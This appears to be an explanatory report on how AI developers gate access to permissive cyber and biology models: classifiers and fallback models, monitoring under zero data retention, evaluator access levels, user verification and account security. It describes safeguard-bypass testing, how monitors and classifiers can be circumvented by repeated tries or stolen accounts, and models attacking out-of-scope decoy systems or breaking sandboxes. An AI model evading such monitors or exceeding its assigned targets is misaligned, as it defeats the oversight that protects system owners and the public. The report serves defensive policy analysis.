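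The design works best when the customer is a victim, for example of stolen credentials or of an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer then has good reason to investigate. It works less well when the customer, or the employee who handles the alerts, is responsible for the misuse, because Anthropic would know that something was wrong but would need the customer's cooperation to find out what it was. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations should make such cases rarer.

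OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the developer a more explicit role in enforcement. OpenAI explained in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would receive the category and severity of an alert and could use them to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who disagreed could share the conversations as part of an appeal. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim until OpenAI published the technical details. Neither company's announcement reported how many attacks its system catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Those figures matter more than the storage arrangements for judging how much safety the systems provide.

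### Why OpenAI limits its most permissive cyber models

Monitoring is most important for the models that refuse the fewest requests. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to accept more security requests. Such a model can look for weaknesses in finished software without seeing the source code. The same request to break into a company's server may be legitimate if the company has hired the person to test it and criminal if it hasn't.

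To tell legitimate requests from harmful ones, OpenAI needs to know about the user, the system under test and the purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on permissive models because OpenAI could not see how they used them. It said this applied especially to third-party platforms, where OpenAI may know less about who is asking and why. If a customer uses zero data retention on a third-party platform, OpenAI has neither a history of requests nor a clear idea of who sent them. An ordinary model would still refuse many harmful requests, but a permissive model would refuse fewer.

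OpenAI has since made the condition more specific. A customer with zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber after setting up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Daybreak customers on Bedrock but no GPT-6 model, which suggests that it releases its newest permissive models on its own services first.

Anthropic similarly requires data retention in its programme for verified security professionals, with a temporary exception for organisations already approved for zero retention. On Bedrock, the programme is open only to customers eligible for EFS, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

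### Outside evaluators

External evaluators need their own channel because they may have to test a model without its safeguards or examine its internal workings, which ordinary customers can't do. But there are few of these evaluators, and the developer can set conditions by contract. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards. Such testing can find problems that other methods miss. Participants in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic reported that the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

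*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines what developers risk by giving third parties access to their models. The RUSI report drew on 39 experts and covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. It distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed records of the model's development.

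The report then uses a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each security threat. High means the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, medium means it makes the threat meaningfully easier, and low means it contributes only a little. Ordinary requests rate high for bypassing safeguards and medium for stealing the model through distillation. Permission to read the model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, rating high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, turning the model to harmful use and keeping access after it should have ended.

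Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical, but the matrix helps a developer match access to the question under test. An evaluator needs only black-box access to check whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but must be able to alter a copy of the model to find out whether somebody could train the refusals away. Too little access is also a risk, since an evaluator who sees only the model's answers may misjudge why it gave them.

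An evaluator can inspect a model's weights without receiving a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequately restricting the files, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and environments that block file exports, along with session logs and credentials that expire.

### A worked choice

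Suppose a developer has a model called Larch that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. No open-weight model can do the same yet. A hospital group, a bank, an electricity company and a university all want to use it.

If the developer keeps Larch in-house, its staff can check widely used open-source code and send out repairs, but the developer pays for the work and none of the four organizations can use Larch to test its own systems. An app would let the hospital's security team ask about suspicious files one at a time. An API would let the team scan thousands of machines automatically, but the bank would not use it if the developer stored its prompts. The bank could use Larch through its existing cloud company, though the developer would see less of how it was used. Only an installed copy would run inside the electricity company's isolated network,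 but the developer would see none of its use there, and a single theft could permanently end the restriction. Downloadable weights would give the university everything it wants, but attackers could download them too.

The closest choice is between the API and the cloud platform. Assume open access to Larch would add 50 units of harm a month and bring 60 units of benefit. The API, with stored conversations, prevents 80% of the harm but loses 30% of the benefit, for a net value of 40 − 18 = 22. The cloud platform, with zero retention, prevents 60% of the harm and loses 10% of the benefit, for a net value of 30 − 6 = 24, which makes it slightly better.

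Then tests show that Larch is twice as dangerous as the developer thought. The API is now worth 80 − 18 = 62 and the cloud platform 60 − 6 = 54, so the developer should accept losing some customers in return for seeing more of how the model is used. If monitoring in customer-held storage raised the cloud platform's figure from 60% to 75%, the platform would be worth 75 − 6 = 69 and would again be the better choice. The developer therefore needs to measure how much misuse this monitoring catches before relying on it, for instance by staging harmless mock attacks.

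If both channels were offered at once, attackers would choose the one with weaker monitoring, so the overall risk would not be an average of the two. The developer decides to release a version of Larch with strict classifiers through its app, its API and the cloud platform. It offers the permissive version only through its own API, where it stores conversations, until the cloud monitoring passes its tests. The hospital can start immediately, while the bank has to wait for the permissive version. The electricity company can build a replica of its control system outside the isolated network and test that, which costs more and may miss flaws in the real one. The university's researchers can study the weights in an environment that prevents them from taking a copy back to their own lab.

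## Setting tiers on one model

A developer can give the public a strict version of a model and approved users a permissive one, as in the Larch example, by running the same weights behind different classifiers. It checks the account behind each request to see which classifiers apply. It can also train a more permissive variant for approved users. Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, while OpenAI combines them with specially trained variants.

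### How Claude Fable handles a request

Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than an outright refusal. A user who asks for an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, may still not get one, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, lacks the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests.

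Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes the two-stage cybersecurity check. A detector called a probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by examining the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A separate language model then reviews whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which a model works as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible.

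The fallback model limits how much help a blocked user can get. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, the underlying model was much stronger. It wrote complete exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against an older version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran without some of the browser's usual defences. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 131.

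A stronger fallback makes a mistaken block less annoying for an honest user, but it also gives more help to a dishonest one. Anthropic had moved the biology fallback to Opus 5 by August 2026. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One reason may be that Opus 5 is already fairly good at writing exploits, as the Firefox results show.

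### What Mythos users get

Mythos 5 first went to members of Project Glasswing, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on. It can vary the safeguards by group because the classifiers are separate from the model's weights. This lets it withhold help that a group doesn't need, such as virology for a hospital's security team or exploits for a vaccine researcher.

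A tier with fewer safeguards still has some restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things, for every approved user. It also warns that users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. Some of these blocks come from classifiers and others from the model itself, which learned in training to refuse certain requests. Changing the classifiers for a tier doesn't remove the model's own refusals.

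Fable and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic therefore doesn't charge extra per token for fewer restrictions. Since October 2026, its cybersecurity tiers have also covered the newer Opus and Sonnet models, so an approved user's permissions apply to several models.

Anthropic has also created a tier in which users get some of the model's work but can't send it requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Security, a product for checking code, can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask for an exploit. A person must approve each fix. Anthropic is helping security companies build similar products.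 This approach reaches many more defenders than direct access would, and it gives a malicious customer much less control over the model. Some risk remains, because a precise description of a flaw also helps someone who wants to exploit it.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified defenders, in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Ordinary users got the model with standard safeguards. Members of the programme got the same model with fewer classifier refusals. A smaller group responsible for defending critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to accept more security requests.

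OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests. In the first, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, which would help check whether a repair has worked. At the default level, the system either blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable software versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit. In the second, the user asks to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live systems and reports that it used the program to break into a vulnerable test service.

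OpenAI combined the most permissive level with stricter verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse to guard against criminal use. It recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defenders, including those who review code, analyse malicious software or check fixes. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for people who still got refusals when doing authorised work. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test.

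The later GPT-6 Cyber is more permissive and more capable. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to some customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Daybreak Blue is its tier for defensive work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the remaining Daybreak Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks and could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately.

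OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA. Results collected in Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* suggest that it does lead Astra, but not on every test. In an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 multistage scenarios at least once, compared with 8 for Astra. On another test, FrontierCyber, it solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96.

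OpenAI's newer cyber models are also better at staying within an assignment. One test included decoy systems outside the assigned work. When given no explicit safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 49.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51% and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. A permissive model needs to stay within its assignment because a tester with permission to attack one company's server could otherwise end up breaking into another's.

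### Changing the filter or training a variant

OpenAI's May arrangement used both methods. The default level and trusted access used the same model with different filtering. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to behave differently from the trusted access model.

Filtering by tier is quicker to adjust than a specialised variant, because a developer can loosen a classifier for one group, tighten it for another or reverse the change without producing new weights. Approved users can also have the strongest model on the day it launches, as Mythos 5 users did. A specialised variant needs its own safety tests and can arrive later. GPT-6 Cyber came two months after OpenAI released Astra broadly.

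Training by tier allows finer changes in behaviour than classifiers do. A classifier can stop an answer or send the request elsewhere, but it can't make the main model better at finding flaws or more careful about whose systems it attacks. Training can also remove a learned refusal, which relaxing the classifiers can't do.

Filtering makes the public product depend heavily on its classifiers. The weights behind Fable contain all of Mythos's abilities, so if the classifiers miss a harmful request, only a refusal by the model can block it at that moment. Training a separate variant doesn't necessarily solve this. GPT-5.5 had about the same cyber abilities as GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI rates the public Astra model Critical too. To avoid relying on refusals and filters, a developer would have to leave the dangerous skill out of the public model, which is difficult when the skill is closely related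 to ordinary programming.

A theft would also have different consequences. Someone who stole Fable's weights would have the Mythos weights too, without the classifiers that run beside them. With the ordinary GPT-5.5, a thief would still have to overcome trained refusals, many of which GPT-5.5-Cyber lacks. GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore the more valuable target of the two, and its developer has another set of weights to protect.

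### Anthropic's test of its tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and divided the programme into three tiers. It then tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security reported that the model made five attempts at each of 10 challenges under each of three settings.

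| Access | Security work it covers | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Code review, repairing known flaws, finding flaws in the user's own source code | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Also investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 0 of 50 | 34 |
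| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Not one of the three settings | Not one of the three settings |

Without verification, the classifiers stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they sometimes let the model start before blocking it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that under Red Team Access the model completed 68% of the attempts, about the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards. The remaining failures therefore reflect the model's limits rather than the classifiers.

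This is good evidence that an honest penetration tester with Red Team Access can use nearly all of the model's ability on such tasks. It is less informative about Defense Access, which lets users analyse an attack but not carry one out, so most of the 46 blocks are what Anthropic intended. A test of whether that tier suits honest defenders would use defensive tasks, such as taking apart malicious software, and count the interruptions.

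The test also leaves the upper tiers largely unexamined. Red Team Access still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) and testing high-risk safety systems. None of the 50 attempts was blocked, so they probably included no such actions.

### Why determined misuse is different

Blocking 50 open attempts does not show an ability to stop someone who keeps changing tactics. Even for open attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. But they were repeated attempts at only 10 challenges, so the uncertainty is greater.

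An attacker can also try many more than 50 times. If each try had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A developer can lower this chance by suspending an account after repeated blocks, but the attacker may open another. The four completed operations under Defense Access matter because a criminal who got into that tier might need only one success. Someone who took over a Red Team account would meet almost no blocks on the tasks that Anthropic tested, so that tier depends much more on monitoring and on the checks before admission.

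Other tests give some idea of how well the classifiers resist deliberate attacks. One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5 with single harmful cyber requests rather than long conversations. The model complied with none of them, even when the requests used publicly known ways of getting past safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5.1 that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, and that it had found no bypass of the most serious kind. It aims to make any remaining bypass slow and costly enough for staff to notice before anyone uses it at scale.

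The fallback model also has to resist misuse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The attackers obtained harmful help, but only of the quality that Opus 4.8 could provide. This is still a failure, though a much better outcome than harmful help from Mythos.

### Biology tiers

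Biology requests are hard to sort by wording alone. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses these examples to explain why someone planning harm could make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

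Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the model had become better at laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This virus is useful for delivering gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

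Since an August update, Fable has been able to explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help doctors with clinical tasks. It still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fill this gap. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, while the other safeguards stay on. By 1 September, Anthropic had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply.

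Researchers outside the programme could lose a lot. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to them as intended, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Including Opus in the programme also makes sense. On a later protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, so restricting only the strongest model would have left a very similar ability in general use.

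OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that it offers to approved organisations. As in cybersecurity, OpenAI uses a separate model, while Anthropic mainly changes the safeguards around a shared one. The October test covered only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how well either company's biology tiers work.

### False alarms

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At a rate of 5%, they would interrupt 50,000 sessions in a million. If 100 of the million sessions involved a serious attempt to cause harm and the classifiers caught 99 of them, the other 49,901 interruptions, or 99.8%, would affect people who meant no harm. If the classifiers caught the same 99 but interrupted only 1% of sessions, that share would still be 99%. This happens with any alarm for a rare event, so a large share of harmless flags does not by itself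 show that a classifier is badly made.

Many of these interruptions are intended under Anthropic's rules. A penetration tester who asks Fable for an exploit may have the system owner's permission, but the classifier is supposed to block the request anyway. The tester needs a different tier, because a more accurate classifier would still block the request. Better accuracy would help a student whose question about cell biology is blocked because it resembles a question about weapons.

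The average also doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions are spread across users. Someone editing letters with Fable might never see one, while a biologist at launch would have seen them constantly. AI researchers objected soon after the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time.

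The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad but defended the decision, arguing that the practical alternative was everyone using Opus all the time, not everyone having Mythos. This is a good argument for releasing Fable in June, since Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The argument weakens as the safeguards improve, because Anthropic then no longer needs such a broad filter to release the model.

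Another complaint was about openness. In July some users were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside testing company found within a day that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to tell users about every switch, but a notice is easy to miss during a long automated job, and benchmark scores don't show it.

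Anthropic has reduced the interruptions several times. For the August update, it rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology requests, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It is still not allowed to search finished programs for flaws without their source code, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Fable 5.2 brought a further reduction of about 55% overall, with about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

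If half of the 50,000 interruptions at launch had concerned biology and half cybersecurity, the August and September changes would have left 3,750 for biology and 10,000 for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 would have cut these to 2,250 and 4,000, a total of 6,250, or about 0.6% of the million sessions. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and the real split may have been uneven.

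Fewer alarms are an improvement only if the classifiers don't miss more harmful requests. Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, whose classifiers caught essentially all of the harmful cyber examples in Anthropic's own test set. The company deliberately kept a safety margin, so some harmless requests still trigger a fallback.

The margin also affects work unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo pointed out that Fable lost these five points to cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a smaller gap for the newer models on a scientific computing test, 74.6% against 75.3%, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

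Some defenders object to the limits of their tier rather than to errors in the filter. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers think the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their case is strong for tasks that open models already do well, because the restriction prevents little harm there, but weaker for tasks that only the best hosted models can do. Either way, they would need a higher tier, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to trust them with it.

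## Verifying and admitting users

A defender who wants fewer restrictions has to persuade the developer that the work is legitimate, because the developer can't tell from the request alone. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check applicants before admitting them and can remove them later. OpenAI's programme, which started as Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak.

### Who may apply

| Tier | Who may apply | Review time |
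|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Target of two weeks, but high demand makes it longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | No target; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals aged 18 or over | No fixed time |
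| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses; a few individuals have access as exceptions | No fixed time |

An applicant who asks Anthropic for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one can use the lower one during the review. Approval applies to one organisation's account, so a researcher with access at home doesn't automatically have it at work. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee a customer admission.

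Both programmes check more than OpenAI's earlier procedure, an ID check introduced in 2025 for organisations seeking API access to certain models. Avivah Litan, an analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified organisations but not the individual users inside them, and that preventing misuse also required monitoring each account for abnormal behaviour.

### Proof of identity and of work

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for ID checks, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. OpenAI uses Persona too, and Biometric Update reported that it also looks at signs of trustworthiness such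 as the condition of the applicant's device.

The main use of an ID check is to connect an account to a real person, who then has more to lose from misusing it and more trouble coming back after a ban. The check can't reveal what that person intends to do.

Applicants also have to show that they do security work. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes the application of Sebastian van de Meer, who writes a German technology blog and reports security flaws to the people responsible for them. In September a classifier interrupted a session in which van de Meer had not planned any offensive security work, and a weaker model took over. Anthropic approved the application after van de Meer showed ID, filled in a form about the intended use and offered the blog and public profiles as evidence. Van de Meer supported the restriction despite the interruption and would have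 worried more if there had been none.

Anthropic has since added detailed requirements for Red Team Access. A security firm can qualify with one item from a short list, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with nothing on the list needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

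Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This should stop careless impostors. The one-year rule slows down anyone setting up a front company, though a well-funded attacker could wait or buy an existing firm. Certificates and CVE credits are better evidence of skill than of honesty, since a skilled criminal might have them too.

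### How many honest applicants a check turns away

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them malicious, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. It admits 5 malicious applicants and rejects 45, and it admits 8,955 legitimate applicants and rejects 995. The malicious share falls from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 1,800 approved users, but about 96% of the people rejected are legitimate.

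The developer rejects 995 legitimate users to stop 45 attackers, or about 22 for each attacker. The check is worth having if an average attacker would do more than 22 times as much harm as an average legitimate user would do good. A stricter check might stop 98% of the attackers and wrongly reject 30% of everyone else. It would admit 1 attacker instead of 5, but exclude 2,985 legitimate users instead of 995. For each of the four extra attackers it stops, it would reject almost 500 more legitimate users. That could be reasonable for a tier that allows attacks on power grids, but probably not for one that mainly helps people analyse malicious software. This difference is a good reason to have several tiers with different checks.

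Letting rejected applicants try again, as Anthropic does after seven days, also changes the result. If everyone rejected by the first check applied once more and the second result were independent of the first, the number of legitimate users excluded would fall from 995 to about 100, and the expected number of attackers admitted would rise from 5 to 9.5. In practice, both effects would be smaller because the same evidence will often lead to the same decision. Attackers may also be more willing to keep trying than busy defenders. The developer can limit this by asking for new evidence each time and comparing applications for signs of the same person.

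These calculations require an estimate of how many applicants are malicious, which a developer can't observe directly. The developer knows which applicants it rejected but not how many of them were attackers, and an attacker it admitted may do nothing suspicious for months.

### Account security

An attacker can also take over an approved account instead of applying for one. If attackers took over one in a thousand of the 8,955 legitimate accounts in the example, they would gain about nine accounts, more than the five they obtained by applying.

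A common way to take over an account is phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into giving away a password or code. OpenAI requires a login that resists phishing, and so does Anthropic for Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic's Defense Access needs only ordinary multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code, until 15 December 2026, when the stricter rule will apply to it too. The usual phishing-resistant method is a passkey, a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user keeps the private key, and the real website has the public one. When the user logs in, the website sends a new random number, which the user's device signs with the private key. The signature also covers the site's address, and the website checks it with the public key. If a fake site gets the user to sign in, the signature covers the fake site's address, so the real site rejects it.

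OpenAI has stricter rules for individuals than for organisations. An individual needs a paid plan and at least one physical security key that holds a passkey nobody can copy to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement. The user must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI says disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. An organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing.

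OpenAI introduced these requirements gradually. From 1 June 2026, individuals needed the setting to use the most permissive models. Yubico, which makes security keys, said in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that all individual members would need a hardware passkey from 1 September. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October.

The protection can shut out the rightful owner. Someone who loses a key can use another registered key or a saved recovery key, but recovery takes at least 48 hours. Someone who loses all of these keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the system. This limit also keeps a thief from getting in by deceiving them.

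A program can log in with an API key, a secret code that it sends with its requests. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment will then work for three and a half days on average instead of indefinitely. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that programs instead prove their identity to a service the organisation already trusts and receive a temporary credential.

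Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access are less clear. The application requirements include replacing keys every seven days, but the setup instructions include turning keys off. The first rule may apply to the whole organisation and the second only to the workspaces where it uses its special access. Organisations in this tier must also use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Anthropic asks them to attest to these measures, so the protection depends partly on their honesty.

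### Permitted targets and resale

OpenAI allows approved users to test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic's default approval covers work on the user's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug hunting within the rules of a company's bug bounty programme. A security firm needs a second approval to work for clients.

Anthropic distinguishes three ways for firms to serve customers. In a managed service, a firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its unedited answers. Firms can apply to offer either. The programme does not yet allow the third, a product that lets customers send requests to the model. A firm can be removed for serving customers without approval.

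OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak is stricter, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve outsiders. These rules exist because resale lets people the developer hasn't checked send requests. The account may still have a real name, a strong login and a good record, but none of these belongs to the person using the model.

Resale is already a problem with ordinary accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single network reselling access to its models had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that some of the traffic was used for distillation. This is weak evidence of how often people resell trusted accounts, which are fewer and harder to get. But a seller who can pass an identity check can offer more valuable access, so a trusted-access programme needs to look for account sharing as well as harmful requests.

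Anthropic told investors that its customer checks vary between channels and that this may limit its ability to stop malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. For a trusted tier, Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring customers of most cloud platforms to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and apply through Anthropic's portal.

### Monitoring, renewal and removal

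The developer continues to check users after admitting them. Anthropic's data retention rule lets it compare an account's requests with the work described in the application. Only people on the team named in that application may join a Red Team or Specialized account. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's Console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the organisation is back under the limit.

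Users mostly have to renew their verification when their account or the rules change. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak access. Turning it back on doesn't restore access, because the user has to repeat the identity check and OpenAI may refuse. This makes it harder for someone who has taken over an account to weaken its protection without consequences, but a user who turns the setting off by mistake faces the same heavy penalty.

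Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It lets rejected applicants reapply with stronger evidence, while OpenAI allows another attempt only in some cases. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. There is a good argument for some secrecy, since an attacker could use a detailed explanation to learn what to fix before trying again. However, after a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users, apologised, and asked them to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. These users had done nothing wrong, so it would be fairer to have a person review their cases than to make them go through the ordinary process again.

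### Limits by country and ownership

Developers also exclude people for reasons other than their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their services only in selected countries. Blockport reported that Anthropic can ban the account of anyone who tries to connect from elsewhere. Daybreak is available in fewer places than OpenAI's ordinary products, so a security researcher may be able to use ChatGPT but be unable to qualify for trusted access. Yubico reported that OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

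Location is a weak test for companies because a business can open a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore banned companies controlled by owners from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries had let them get around the earlier limits.

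Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 80% of a firm in Singapore. Anthropic would refuse the Singapore firm, even if all its employees lived in Singapore. The case is harder if a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 80% of a software firm. The Shanghai company's indirect share of the software firm is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 48%, which is below the threshold. But it has a majority at each step, so it can probably decide what the software firm does. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably cover this case, though someone would have to check both layers of ownership to find out.

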